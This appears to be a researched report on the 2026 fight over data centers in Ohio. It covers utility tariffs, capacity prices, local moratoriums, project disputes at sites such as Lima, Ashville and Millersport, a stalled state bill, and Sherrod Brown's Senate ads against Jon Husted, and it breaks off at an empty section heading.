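Data center companies and some economists argue that large customers can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a utility's spending is fixed, because a power line costs about the same to maintain however much power it carries. Spreading that spending over more customers can lower each one's share.

Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on its lines and its customers use 1,000 megawatts at the peak. It has to collect $100,000 per megawatt. If a 250-megawatt data center can use the existing lines, the cost falls to $80,000 per megawatt. But if the utility has to spend another $50 million a year to serve it, the cost rises to $120,000.

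The argument depends on whether the system has spare capacity, and Ohio's did not. AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023 because it could not serve them all, and PJM had too few power plants to meet its own target. The argument may prove right over a longer period. If companies build enough new power plants and data centers pay for the lines they need, the data centers' payments could help cover the cost of the older grid.

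In *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a related argument against charging data centers too much. It says that connecting to AEP's grid can take four to five years, while a company can install its own gas turbine in 12 to 18 months. A data center that leaves the grid pays nothing toward the grid's cost. Other customers lose if the data center would have paid more than it cost to serve, but gain if it would have paid less.

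### AEP Ohio's large-load tariff

Central Ohio's peak demand was about 4,000 megawatts in 2023. AEP Ohio had already signed agreements to connect another 4,000 megawatts of data centers by 2030, and developers had proposed 30,000 more. If the utility built power lines for all of them and only some opened, its other customers would have to pay for the unused lines.

Large-load tariffs set special terms for very large electricity users. In July 2025, PUCO ordered AEP to create one that applies only to data centers (PUCO, 2025). A new data center that needs more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, for up to 12 years, even if it uses less (Power Magazine, *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*). A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 therefore pays for 85. A data center can ask AEP to transfer up to a quarter of its reserved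 capacity to another customer, according to the law firm Vorys.

The tariff also required companies to request a study of what their project would need and pay a fee of $10,000 to $100,000 within 45 days. Those that missed the deadline lost their place in line.

By February 2026, the 30,000 megawatts of requests had shrunk to 5,642 megawatts of signed agreements, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. AEP presented this as proof that the tariff had removed speculative projects. It probably had, since $100,000 is very little to a company serious about building a data center. But the 12-year commitment is a much bigger obstacle, and some developers may have taken real projects to other utilities or chosen to generate their own power.

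The smaller queue may help customers well beyond AEP's territory. PJM builds its demand forecasts partly from what utilities report, so fewer speculative projects in Ohio should lower the forecast and reduce pressure on the capacity price.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the tariff and proposed another version, which would have shifted more costs onto households, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026). Manufacturers objected for a different reason. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) cites its own expert's testimony that the tariff could create "several billion dollars in new costs to customers". The association adds that the guaranteed payments increase AEP's revenue, which gives the utility a reason to keep building. PUCO rejected both challenges.

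The tariff leaves other customers with several costs. It did not initially apply to data centers that already had service or a contract, according to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page. New Project Media puts AEP's data center agreements at nearly 18,000 megawatts, which suggests that the utility signed agreements for about 12,000 of those megawatts outside the new terms. The tariff also covers only AEP Ohio's territory. In February 2026 two state representatives, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed similar rules for every utility in Ohio, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Reps. Thomas, Rader Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Shield Ohio Ratepayers* (2026).

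In August 2026, PUCO also acted to keep data centers from raising the default electricity rate, which Ohioans pay if they don't choose a supplier and which utilities set through auctions. If a large data center suddenly switched to the default rate, AEP might have to buy much more power and spread the cost over everyone paying that rate. Under the new order, a data center must give 180 days' notice before switching, and AEP must buy power for it separately and charge it the full cost (VW Independent, *PUCO issues customer protection order*, 2026).

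None of these rules changes the capacity price, which is the largest cost to households that anyone has traced to data centers. A data center under AEP's tariff can pay for every line it needs and all the power it uses, and still raise the capacity price for a family in Toledo. Bowring told Utility Dive that, under PJM's existing rules, this made it impossible for technology companies to keep their March 2026 White House pledge to protect customers. He wants data centers to arrange their own power supply or buy capacity in a separate auction, which would need approval from FERC rather than from Ohio officials.

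## Local fights and the stalled state bill, late 2025 to August 2026

Households all over Ohio paid higher electricity bills, but the first organized opposition to data centers came from people who lived near them. It began about ten months before Brown started attacking Husted over the issue.

Jerome Township, northwest of Columbus, passed the state's first data center moratorium in September 2025, according to Signal Ohio. Amazon would pay no property tax for years on its two large data centers there, although local police and firefighters served them. Neighbors complained of a constant "industrial buzz". Wezlynn Davis, a Republican who was then a township trustee, later said the noise might comply with the rules but was "not tolerable for our residents" (Baram, 2026).

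The next month, a developer withdrew his application to rezone 300 acres of farmland in Preble County, near the Indiana border, after residents began organizing a referendum. In November the village of Lordstown, near Youngstown, banned data centers. The developer of a $3.6 billion project sued, and in December the village replaced the ban with a temporary moratorium.

In December 2025, Signal Ohio wrote that data centers were not yet a statewide political issue. Brown's ads therefore can't have created the opposition to data centers, though they may have directed it at Husted.

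### What a town can refuse

Moratoriums spread quickly in 2026. In early March, Axios' *Ohio's data center surge faces local resistance* (2026) counted at least 18 communities that had passed or considered one. *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the Ohio Capital Journal's September 18 count of more than 125 in force. Only about 6 percent of Ohio's more than 2,000 cities, villages and townships had one.

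Some of the moratoriums seem to have been precautions. In one township that Ashland Source covered, the argument for a pause was that it gave residents "peace of mind" for at least two years while the trustees rewrote the zoning rules.

How much a community can do about data centers depends on what kind of government it has. Ohio's constitution gives cities and villages broad powers to govern themselves. Townships, which cover the land outside cities and villages, have only the powers the legislature grants. Townships can use zoning to control where a data center goes and set conditions on it, but excluding the whole industry would be legally risky. "We can't just ban an industry," a trustee in Vienna Township told WYSU (2026). His township was considering limits on noise and on how much power a data center could use.

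Counties can restrict projects only where they control the zoning. Butler County's commissioners passed a moratorium in June 2026, but it did not cover any city, village or township with its own zoning code, according to WYSU's *Butler County Commissioners approve short-term data center moratorium* (2026). Athens County has no countywide zoning, so its commissioners could pass only a non-binding resolution in August, according to Athens County Independent's *Commissioners adopt anti-data center resolution*.

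A moratorium is temporary and may not stop a project already under way. Jerome Township approved data center permits after passing a moratorium, according to Columbus Dispatch reporting that WYSU cites.

Residents who disagree with their officials can sometimes force a vote. Baram reports that in 2023 the legislature made this much harder in townships by raising the signatures needed for a zoning referendum from 8 to 35 percent of the last vote for governor. City residents can also propose changes to their city's charter. Trenton's council refused to put one such proposal, a data center ban, on the ballot, even though supporters had collected more than twice the required signatures. The Ohio Supreme Court overruled the council on September 1, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*.

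Local governments have even less control over the power plants that developers increasingly build beside their data centers. The Ohio Power Siting Board, a state body, decides on plants of 50 megawatts or more. In the Columbus suburb of Hilliard, Amazon used a fast-track state process to site 228 gas-powered fuel cells next to an elementary school without a city vote, according to *The Power Plant Next Door* (Goodnight, 2026), published by the advocacy group Innovation Ohio. Between January 2025 and August 2026, developers applied to build eight gas plants that would supply a customer directly, seven of them for new data centers.

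### Google near Lima

Google had arranged most of what it needed for a $500 million data center near Lima, in northwestern Ohio, before the public knew it was involved. Signal Ohio found that Google worked through a company called Bistrozzi LLC. In April 2025, Allen County set up a tax zone that would exempt 75 percent of the data center's value from property tax. The next month, Bistrozzi and the county commissioners signed a three-year secrecy agreement.

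Bistrozzi began buying land in American Township that August. It spent about $45 million on 373 acres, or roughly $120,000 an acre, many times the usual price of Ohio farmland. In September the city of Lima agreed to sell it 5 to 10 million gallons of water a day for 20 years. Google did not reveal that it was behind the project until March 2026.

That month residents packed a hearing to oppose an air permit for 115 backup generators. Of the 325 written comments Signal Ohio obtained, only two supported the project. Local opinion was probably less one-sided than the comments, since most people who write to a regulator have an objection. In a Bowling Green State University poll that April, about three in five Ohioans had an unfavorable view of a data center being built in their hometown.

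The Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) granted the permit in late May and limited the generators to 500 hours a year. The agency said that it had to judge the application against federal air standards and that residents' broader worries about asthma and cancer were a matter for health departments. Construction had already begun by then. Some neighbors reported problems with their wells, and Google distributed a flier apologizing for any disruption. None of the residents Signal Ohio interviewed expected to stop the project.

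Google called confidentiality agreements a common practice in industrial real estate, and they have a reasonable purpose, since a company that reveals its plans early may have to pay more for land. But here they also kept residents from learning who the developer was until local officials had agreed to the tax break and the water sale, when residents had little left to influence.

### Ashville and the right to vote

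Ashville, a village of about 4,500 people south of Columbus, had a strong financial reason to want a data center. It needed about $35 million of sewer and other infrastructure improvements to satisfy environmental regulators, and the data center company EdgeConneX was offering a deal worth $102 million, according to Scioto Post's *Ashville at a Crossroads* (2026). The village administrator told Signal Ohio that without the company's help, the sewer work would cost each household about $127 a month. If Ashville has about 1,800 households, that would raise $2.7 million a year, roughly the payment on a 20-year loan of $35 million, so his estimate seems reasonable.

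EdgeConneX wanted to build two data center buildings and an 800-megawatt gas plant. On April 6, 2026, the village council voted 5–1 to approve an outline of a future agreement with the company. Most of it was not binding, but the village committed to exempt the project from its own moratorium and use its best efforts to approve the permits. In return, EdgeConneX would pay certain legal and engineering costs and give the village between $50,000 and $100,000 to hire advisers.

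The council declared the resolution an emergency, which let it take effect immediately and exempted it from a referendum. Residents petitioned for one anyway and collected 669 valid signatures, enough to qualify. The village's fiscal officer refused to certify the petition, so the residents sued.

They won on August 7. In *State ex rel. McNamara-Smith v. Grube* (2026), the Supreme Court of Ohio ruled that the council had not given a specific reason for declaring an emergency. The resolution mostly repeated standard legal language about public peace, health and safety. It added that the project should not be "unnecessarily delayed", but did not explain how the usual 30-day wait would delay it.

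One of the seven justices dissented in part, although Baram calls the ruling unanimous. She wanted the court to decide first whether the resolution was an administrative act, which cannot be put to a referendum under Ohio law. The majority left that question to the county board of elections.

The ruling helped opponents elsewhere, but a council can still pass an emergency measure if it gives a better reason. The court cited an earlier case in which a village had explained that little time was left in the construction season.

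Ashville residents voted against the project in November. Construction had already started by then, according to Rogelberg. Repealing the resolution should bring the project back under the village's moratorium, but it can't determine whether the gas plant goes ahead, because the plant needed approval from the Power Siting Board (The Marietta Times, 2026).

### Millersport's gas plant

In May 2025, Vantage Data Centers announced a project on 500 acres of former farmland in Millersport, a village on Buckeye Lake east of Columbus. The Power Siting Board held a hearing at the local school on August 17, 2026. By then, even the fiercest critics assumed that Vantage would finish the $2.1 billion data center, and they had come to oppose its power plant, Signal Ohio reported.

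Another company, Advanced Power, planned to power the data center with 40 gas turbines, 132 diesel generators and a large battery system. The plant could generate up to 1,300 megawatts, according to Farm and Dairy's *OPSB schedules local hearings for 2 proposed natural gas plants*. All of its electricity would go to Vantage, so the data center would need little or no grid power.

Politicians in both parties were asking data centers to bring their own power to protect other customers' bills. For people in Millersport, this meant living near a power plant. One resident, Lorrie Hoover, accused the industry of turning the lake into its "exhaust pipe."

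The monitoring group Oil and Gas Watch estimated that the plant would emit 6.6 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, as much as 1.4 million cars. A plant this size would emit about that much if it ran at full power all year, so actual emissions would probably be lower. The group also estimated 1,600 tons of other air pollutants, which are more relevant to the neighbors' health. Neither the developers nor the state agencies would give Signal Ohio their own estimates.

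Residents also objected to the tax breaks. The state had granted Vantage a 50 percent sales tax exemption through 2035. The exemption was worth at least $83 million and could cover some of the gas plant's costs. The plant would also benefit from a 2025 state law that lowered property taxes on new generating equipment. The siting board had until November 26 to rule on the plant.

### Ports Pike

Ports Pike, the project for OpenAI in Pike County, is much larger than any of these. SB Energy is developing it with OpenAI, the chip company Nvidia and the US Department of Energy, according to the Times Leader. The site, near Piketon, is a former federal uranium plant that made fuel for nuclear weapons during the Cold War and closed in 2001.

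The data center would use 800 megawatts of electricity at first and eventually 8,000. By the estimate given earlier, 8,000 megawatts is as much as 6.4 million average homes use, which is more homes than Ohio has. The first phase of the data center's gas plant would generate 2,000 megawatts and open by the end of 2028, and later phases would bring the total to 10,000, according to Matter News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country’s Largest Gas Power Plant*. No gas plant now operating in the United States is that large.

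Other figures for the plant vary. Signal Ohio gives its capacity as 8,000 megawatts, possibly because that is what the data center would use. PUCO Chair Jenifer French gave state senators the larger figure in *PUCO Chair French Senate Energy Testimony* (French, 2026), put the plant's cost at $33 billion, and described the plant as a partnership with Japan. Signal Ohio puts the cost of the whole project, including the data center, at $500 billion.

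The Times Leader reported that the project could bring 35,000 jobs to Ohio through 2032 and $120 million in community investment. The end date suggests that most of the jobs are in construction. The community investment comes to about 24 cents for every $1,000 of the project's reported cost.

People in Pike County were more welcoming than those in Lima or Millersport. Many had worked at the uranium plant or had relatives who did, and they wanted a new employer on the site. But one local at an open house for the gas plant told a reporter that the area was "too stupid to say no to anything". Residents had little power to block the development, because the land is federal and the Power Siting Board decides on the gas plant.

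OpenAI confirmed its role in Ohio's largest data center project in August 2026, about when the NRSC sent its memo. The confirmation made the project a national story just as data centers were becoming an issue in the Senate campaign.

### Adams County and the statewide ban

Adams County, on the Ohio River southwest of Piketon, has two former coal plant sites, Stuart and Killen. Such sites attract data center developers because they already have high-capacity grid connections. In February 2026, the local utility told PJM it had received a request for up to 1,300 megawatts of power near the Stuart site, starting in 2028, according to *Residents mobilize as data center discussions gain momentum* (Applegate, 2026).

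The county commissioners said that month that no company had sent them a formal plan and that they had no decision to make, according to *Data Center debate emerges in Adams County amid calls for transparency* (People's Defender, 2026). But emails described in *Records show growing developer interest in Adams County ahead of public debate* (Applegate, 2026) show that developers had been contacting local officials since early 2025. Both accounts can be true, because developers usually investigate a site long before they apply. An opponent interviewed in *Inside the Fight to Stop a Data Center in Ohio* (Food & Water Watch, 2026) said the county's development director had also signed a secrecy agreement.

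By April the commissioners had named Amazon as the company behind the potential project, according to the People's Defender article *Commissioners say Amazon behind potential data center* (2026). The project was still only a proposal in October, but long before then residents had stopped waiting for a formal application and begun trying to ban large data centers statewide.

In March, a group from the area filed a petition to amend Ohio's constitution, according to WYSU's *Group proposes constitutional amendment to ban huge AI data centers in Ohio* (2026). The amendment would ban construction of any data center with an "aggregate monthly demand or peak load" above 25 megawatts, as quoted in Geauga County Maple Leaf's *Grassroots Group Pushes Statewide Ban on Large-Scale Data Centers*. That limit would rule out AI campuses but could still allow small server buildings. AEP Ohio's large-load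 tariff uses the same threshold.

The Ohio Ballot Board cleared the petition on April 2. The organizers then had until July 1 to collect more than 413,000 valid signatures from at least half of Ohio's 88 counties, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026). The organizers, all volunteers, needed about 4,600 signatures a day.

The volunteers collected tens of thousands of signatures, according to the Ohio Mayors Alliance's *Data Centers, Local Control, and What's Next at the Statehouse*, but gave up on the 2026 ballot. The group, now called Conserve Ohio, is aiming for 2027, Henry reported in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*. Campaigns for statewide measures often pay people to collect signatures, so an all-volunteer group could easily fall short even with a popular proposal. In one poll, 71 percent of Ohio voters supported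 a temporary ban on data centers, according to *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds*, a Washington Post story republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Neither Senate candidate supported even a temporary ban. Brown said he hadn't heard of the petition, according to the Post's story.

### Environmentalists, conservatives and construction workers

The opposition brought together people who rarely agree about politics. Before a hearing in Ashville that August, three activists told Signal Ohio they expected a lively event: Cathy Cowan Becker of the environmental group Save Ohio Parks; Marcell Strbich, a conservative "election integrity" advocate; and Stephanie Stock, a longtime anti-vaccine lobbyist.

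Opponents of data centers could have different reasons. An environmentalist could object to the gas plants, a farmer to the loss of farmland, and a conservative to secret deals between officials and large companies. The leaders in southern Ohio included a lawyer and Nikki Gerber, an outdoor-tourism guide from Adams County (Gearino, 2026, *Inside Ohio's Revolt Against Data Centers*).

This mattered for Husted because much of the opposition was in rural areas that usually vote Republican. Alex Triantafilou, the state Republican chairman, acknowledged to the Post that anger was growing on the right. Angry Republicans could still vote for Husted, though, especially if Brown's position on data centers seemed much the same.

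The building trades were the industry's most visible supporters in Ohio. At the Millersport hearing, leaders of the local electricians, pipefitters, operating engineers, carpenters and other trades said the project would provide well-paid work and spare their members from traveling for jobs. They also said it would bring tax revenue to schools, police and fire departments.

The developers promised about 6,600 construction jobs at the gas plant over three years and 2,500 at the data center. Together the two sites would have at least 70 permanent jobs. If the 6,600 figure counts each year of work as a separate job, about 2,200 people would be working on the plant at a time, which is still a lot of work for the trades. Tim Burga, president of the Ohio AFL-CIO, the state's main labor federation, told the Post that data centers also create good union jobs in security and maintenance.

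Dorsey Hager, who leads the central Ohio building trades council, argued that the Millersport project wouldn't add to rising electricity prices because it would generate its own power. He was largely right about capacity prices, as long as the data center didn't rely on the grid for backup. But its power plant would buy a lot of natural gas, and more demand for gas can make electricity more expensive for everyone.

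Most of the union representatives came from Columbus or its suburbs, and residents complained that the representatives wouldn't have to breathe the plant's emissions. A few people from outside the building trades also spoke for the project, including Matthew Santurello, a 25-year-old security supervisor at the Vantage site who lived a few miles away. He said people his age in retail jobs couldn't afford to buy a house, and that data center jobs paid better.

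The unions' support also made Democrats cautious. Brown, a longtime ally of organized labor, hesitated to attack data centers until July.

### DeWine's pause and House Bill 646

The legislature set up a bipartisan joint committee on data centers. At its four-hour June 1 hearing, audience members applauded and gave angry testimony. Gerber was among those who spoke.

New awards of the data center tax break stopped the same day. DeWine had announced the pause in May, after the break's real cost became public. He had vetoed a repeal less than a year earlier, and legislators were considering an override, according to KJK's *Ohio halts data center tax incentive amid growing debate* (2026). The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, called the pause "myopic" because other states would keep their exemptions, according to WHK Radio's *Data center tax breaks paused as lawmakers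 study impact*. The pause did not affect existing agreements, including those with Google, Amazon and Meta.

House Republicans' broader plan, House Bill 646, would have cut the sales tax exemption for new projects from 100 percent to 50 percent, the rate Vantage already had, and reduced property tax breaks by roughly half. It would also have required data centers to build their own power plants or sign long-term electricity contracts, and to follow the industry's best practices for saving water.

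The bill's electricity rules would have created a separate class of rates for data centers, with minimum charges. Manufacturers, who also use a lot of electricity, worried that the legislature might single them out next. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association also warned in *Rushed HB 646 is 'Opposite of Customer Protection'* (2026) that the rules could raise costs for everyone. Its energy engineer, John Seryak, argued that minimum charges could inflate utilities' demand forecasts, leading them to build unnecessary power lines and pushing up PJM's capacity prices.

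AEP Ohio's experience suggests otherwise. Its large-load tariff also has minimum charges, and requests from data centers fell by more than 80 percent after the tariff took effect. Seryak instead proposed letting large customers pay for grid upgrades up front. That would protect other customers if a data center closed early or never opened, but it would not address capacity prices.

The bill stalled on June 10, the last day of lawmaking before a break until mid-November. The Senate sent it back to committee, and Huffman and other House leaders called off a final vote late that night. Huffman said members were frustrated that the bill would not fully end the sales tax exemption. Some felt the state had hidden the exemption's growing cost from them.

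Kent Smith, a Democratic state senator, said in the Ohio Senate's *Smith Statement on Delayed Data Center Legislation* (2026) that Republicans "could have ended this tax giveaway" that night but chose not to. The bill as written would only have halved the tax break. Republicans had large enough majorities in both chambers to halve or end it without Democratic votes, but they left for the summer with no new law on data centers and would not return until after the election.

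## Sherrod Brown's advertising campaign, summer 2026

Brown aired his first ad about data centers in the week of July 6, about a month after Ohio's legislators went home without passing House Bill 646. By late August he had released at least three, and political circles in the state were "talking about little else", according to WVXU. His record on data centers was short and, until that summer, mostly friendly to the industry.

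### Brown's position before July

Sivaraman found that in 2010, during his first Senate term, Brown secured $2.8 million for a research center near Dayton to develop water cooling for large data centers. In 2015 he issued a press release welcoming Amazon's new data center in New Albany, near Columbus. He called it "great news for New Albany and central Ohio" and said Amazon's growth showed that people wanted to raise families there. In August 2026 the Republican Party republished the statement on its website in Lovell's *Sherrod Brown's Data Center Flip-Flop Exposes Stunning Hypocrisy*.

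Sivaraman found no other public statement on data centers from Brown's 32 years in Congress. On that evidence, Brown praised the industry once and never publicly objected to the data center tax break, which was already four years old in 2015. Republicans had a fair point about this record, but the break cost far less in 2015, and its real cost became public only in 2026, when DeWine and Husted also changed their positions on it.

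Brown doesn't seem to have followed the issue closely in the spring of 2026. Volunteers had been collecting signatures since April for a statewide ban on large data centers, but in a June Washington Post story, which The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, he said he was unaware of the effort. He was already saying that investors should pay for the electricity, "Not the people who live in Zanesville or Coshocton or in Cambridge", three small cities in eastern Ohio.

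Later that month he told Spectrum News that Ohio should "eliminate the tax breaks" and that data centers should limit their water use, according to Signal Ohio. Republican legislators had already voted to repeal the tax break a year earlier, and DeWine had just paused new awards.

As late as July 1, Brown was blaming higher electricity bills on House Bill 6 rather than data centers. Husted had supported the 2019 law, which was at the center of the bribery case. Brown wrote on X that rates had gone up $663 a year since it passed. Abernethy (2026), in *Sherrod Brown blames HB 6 for electric bill spike*, rated this half true for the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, because the increase was real but the law had caused little of it. Noah Dormady, an energy policy professor at Ohio State University who had been an expert witness in the bribery case, called it "irresponsible" to attribute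 all of the increase to the law. He blamed demand from data centers, the auctions in which Ohio utilities buy power, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

Brown's campaign answered that House Bill 6 had "contributed" to the rise in electricity bills, and cited a study that put the cost to Ohioans of the law's subsidies at $527 million. A week later, Brown attributed the same rise to data centers, which explained more of it than House Bill 6 did, but not all of it.

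### The three ads

*Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race* (Cama, 2026) dates the first television ad to the week before July 14. WOSU's *Ad targets Husted on data center support* (2026) includes a transcript. The narrator says that Husted "spent years aggressively recruiting data centers", cut "sweetheart tax deals" and fast-tracked approvals while residents watched their electricity bills "explode". The ad then cuts to a news clip in which a presenter introduces Husted as a senator with a lot of experience of data centers, so the clip presumably dates from 2025 or later, when he was in the Senate. The narrator ends by asking who Husted is "really working for".

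Brown released two more ads around July 20, according to *Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (Parks, 2026). One again attacked the tax breaks. In the other, Brown promised to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity.

WCPO's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried* quotes the harshest wording, which calls Husted "a chief reason Ohio has so many of those centers" and says he "force-fed the massive energy-sucking facilities". This wording probably comes from the second ad, since it isn't in the transcript of the first. An ad quoted in NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) accused Husted of giving corporations more than $2.5 billion in tax breaks and making electric bills "spike by thousands of dollars".

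Brown had spent "millions of dollars" on the summer campaign by August 19, according to Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026). No published figure breaks that spending down by ad. Using data from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, NPR found that ads mentioning data centers accounted for about $5.3 million of spending in Senate races nationwide between January and August. If that count is complete, Brown's side spent at most that much on its summer attack on data centers, or about 1 percent of the more than $500 million eventually spent on advertising in the Ohio race.

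### "The face of data centers"

The first ad opens by saying of Husted, "He's been called the face of data centers in Ohio", without saying who called him that. WVXU attributes the phrase to Husted's "opposition", while Axios and Signal Ohio attribute it to Brown. None of them mentions the phrase being used before the ad. Brown's campaign most likely came up with it and added "He's been called" to make it sound like common knowledge. By the end of August, Brown had spent millions of dollars calling Husted the face of data centers.

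The idea behind the slogan was plausible. In mid-July, WOSU host Mike Thompson described Husted as the DeWine administration's point person on economic development and said he had recruited many of the companies. Brown used similar language in August, calling Husted the "point man" for Ohio's data centers.

### How accurate the ads were

Husted did spend years recruiting data centers. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) notes that he promoted them throughout his time as lieutenant governor and called them a tremendous economic opportunity for Ohioans. When Thompson asked whether this made Husted vulnerable, the Republican strategist Mike Gonidakis didn't dispute the record but said that Brown had been a senator when the first data centers arrived and had kept quiet about them.

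The claim that Husted was "a chief reason" Ohio has so many data centers is harder to support, because the tax break and some of the first large campuses came before he was lieutenant governor. "Force-fed" is even less accurate, because local officials usually agreed to the projects, as they did in Lima, even if residents found out too late to object.

The "sweetheart tax deals" were real, but the ad's wording suggests that Husted negotiated them himself, when in fact a state board awarded them.

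Brown's $2.5 billion figure likely comes from the advocacy group Innovation Ohio (2026), which wrote in May 2026 that "Ohio policymakers" had given the data center industry $2.5 billion between 2017 and 2024, and almost $1.57 billion more in 2025. If so, the figure covers Husted's six years as lieutenant governor and the two years before them, but leaves out 2025, the most expensive year, when Husted was already in the Senate.

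Innovation Ohio's total is hard to check. The state lost about $555 million in 2024, which leaves about $1.9 billion of the total for the previous seven years, or almost $280 million a year. That average is twice the tax department's forecast for 2025. But the department badly underestimated the 2025 cost, so the advocacy group's total may well be more accurate.

Little evidence supports the ad's claim that Husted fast-tracked approvals. Its narrator names no project that he hurried along, and Brown's statement to Signal Ohio about the ad doesn't mention approvals. The fast-track state process that Amazon used in Hilliard covers power plants, not data centers. Husted may have privately pressed agencies to move faster, but Brown would have had good reason to present any evidence of that.

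The weakest claim is that Husted made bills rise by thousands of dollars. Abernethy, using state data, puts the increase in an average household's bill between 2019 and June 2026 at about $702 a year. If it had built up steadily from October 2019, a household would have paid roughly $2,300 extra by then:

6⅔ years × $702 ÷ 2 = $2,340

Bills rose mostly after 2021, so the true total is probably a little under $2,000. "Thousands" is a slight exaggeration even for the whole increase. Fuel prices and other causes account for most of that increase.

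Starting in June 2025, data centers added an estimated $10 to $15 a month per household through capacity prices, for a total of $170 to $255 by the election 17 months later. PolitiFact cites a similar figure from the New York Times, at least $15 a month on a typical Ohio bill in the summer of 2025. At $15 a month, it would take 11 years to reach $2,000. PJM sets the capacity price regionally, so Husted could have prevented very little of even this smaller sum.

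Brown wasn't the only Democrat to overstate the effect. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wrote in June that bills near large data centers had risen by as much as 267 percent in five years. McCullough (2026), in *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*, rated that mostly false because the figure was for wholesale costs. But he found that data centers had raised utilities' costs and that customers were paying for the increase. Brown could accurately have said the same about Ohio.

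### What Brown proposed

The first ad contained no policy. Signal Ohio pointed out that it wasn't a "contrast ad", in which a candidate follows the attack with his own position. A viewer who disliked data centers could assume that Brown would stop them.

Brown had no such plan. He wanted to end the tax break and make data centers pay for their electricity. He also wanted companies to treat and recirculate their water, and communities to know more about projects before deciding on them. At a stop in Ironton, on the Ohio River, on July 11, he said approval should be "a local decision with everyone knowing what is at stake". Husted also called data centers a local issue and wanted them to pay for their power. By late July he opposed new awards of the tax break as well, so the two men's remaining disagreement was mostly about the past.

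Both candidates for governor went further than Brown. Amy Acton, the Democrat, supported a moratorium on projects that failed to meet standards on costs, union labor, transparency and the environment. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican, wanted to halt new projects until legislators required data centers to give nearby residents free electricity. Brown didn't respond when Sivaraman asked about Acton's policy, and he took no position on a moratorium.

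Austin Baurichter, a lawyer who volunteers for Conserve Ohio, the group behind the proposed statewide ban, compared the candidates' promises to handing an umbrella to someone drowning in a flood. He wanted a full 12-month halt. He estimated that about 65 percent of the group's members were conservatives or had voted for Trump in 2024. A Democrat could rarely hope to reach such voters, but Brown was offering them much less than they had asked for. Baurichter expected "any reasonable person" opposed to data centers to vote for the "lesser of two evils".

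A senator also has limited power over most of what Brown proposed. Only Ohio's legislature can repeal the tax break. David Klaus, a former Energy Department official who has written about the limits of federal action on data centers' utility bills, pointed out to Sivaraman that state regulators set many of the terms on which utilities serve data centers. Congress could still change the rules for regional markets such as PJM, but Brown promised to make data centers pay the "full cost" without saying how.

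### Why Democrats had hesitated

Construction work was the main reason. Dorsey Hager of the central Ohio building trades estimated in May that data centers provided at least 40 percent of his members' working hours. A Democrat who attacked data centers was criticizing the largest source of work for a group that had long supported the party.

The industry's money was another reason. Technology companies had put tens of millions of dollars into the midterms, some of it to defeat candidates who wanted to regulate AI. Signal Ohio reported that one political action committee, Leading the Future, had raised $75 million for federal races. Some Democrats also worried about how outright opposition would look. Chris Gibbs, who chairs the state party's rural caucus, told the Post that being "the party of 'no' all the time" would hurt Democrats, and that they should help communities get better deals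 from the companies.

David Niven, the University of Cincinnati political scientist, told Signal Ohio why Brown attacked data centers even though it meant opposing unions. Niven once wrote speeches for Ted Strickland, a Democratic governor of Ohio, and he called opposing a union "a bitter pill" for any Democrat. But he said many Ohio unions had become "fair-weather fans" of the party and were not very good at delivering votes, so a candidate had to choose between serving their agenda and trying to win. Attacking data centers was popular with voters in both parties, and Niven thought Brown could gain more support from those voters than he would lose from the unions.

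The risk was probably easier to accept because polling averages in mid-July showed the candidates roughly tied, even though Republicans had already spent heavily attacking Brown. Jake Zuckerman of Signal Ohio said on the WOSU program that anger about data centers, like several other issues that year, did not divide neatly by party, and he wondered whether any candidate could "channel that anger".

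### The unions' endorsements

The endorsements partly support Niven's account. Three construction union organizations that backed Brown in 2024 had switched to Husted long before the first ad. The Northwest Ohio Building and Construction Trades Council, which represents 18 local unions around Toledo, endorsed Husted on August 21, 2025, according to his campaign's *Husted Endorsed by 18 Affiliated Local Unions in Northwest Ohio* (2025). Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that two locals of the operating engineers, who run cranes and other heavy equipment, endorsed him that fall. One of them, Local 18, covers most of the state.

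Three boilermakers' locals also switched to Husted later, according to the International Brotherhood of Boilermakers' *Boilermakers L-85, L-105 and L-744 endorse Jon Husted*. The Cleveland building trades council endorsed Husted as well, though his press release doesn't list it among the groups that had previously supported Brown. His campaign put the council's membership at more than 10,000 workers in 29 unions.

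Brown kept the support of other large construction unions. The electricians' union endorsed him on August 18, 2025 (IBEW, 2025), the plumbers and pipefitters' union eight days later (UA, 2025), and the painters' union in October (IUPAT, 2025). These endorsements also came long before the ads, and the unions gave Brown's record on labor as their reason.

Reports conflict on whether the statewide building trades endorsed Brown. Sivaraman wrote that their council endorsed him in March, but Signal Ohio reported in July that ACT Ohio, the trades' statewide political organization, was neutral in the Senate race and supported Ramaswamy for governor. The council and ACT Ohio may be separate bodies that made different decisions, or Sivaraman may have had the previous campaign in mind, since the state building trades endorsed Brown in March 2024, as his campaign announced in *ICYMI* (2024).

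The best evidence on whether the ads lost Brown any union support comes from central Ohio, where most of the state's big data centers are. On July 24, after all three ads had come out, Hager's Columbus/Central Ohio Building and Construction Trades Council still listed Brown as its choice for the Senate in its *C/COBCTC 2026 General Election Endorsements* (2026). Its workers had the most to lose if Ohio turned against data centers. Their leaders may have concluded that a candidate who wanted to tax data centers, but not stop them, was no great threat to their jobs.

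### How much advertising there was

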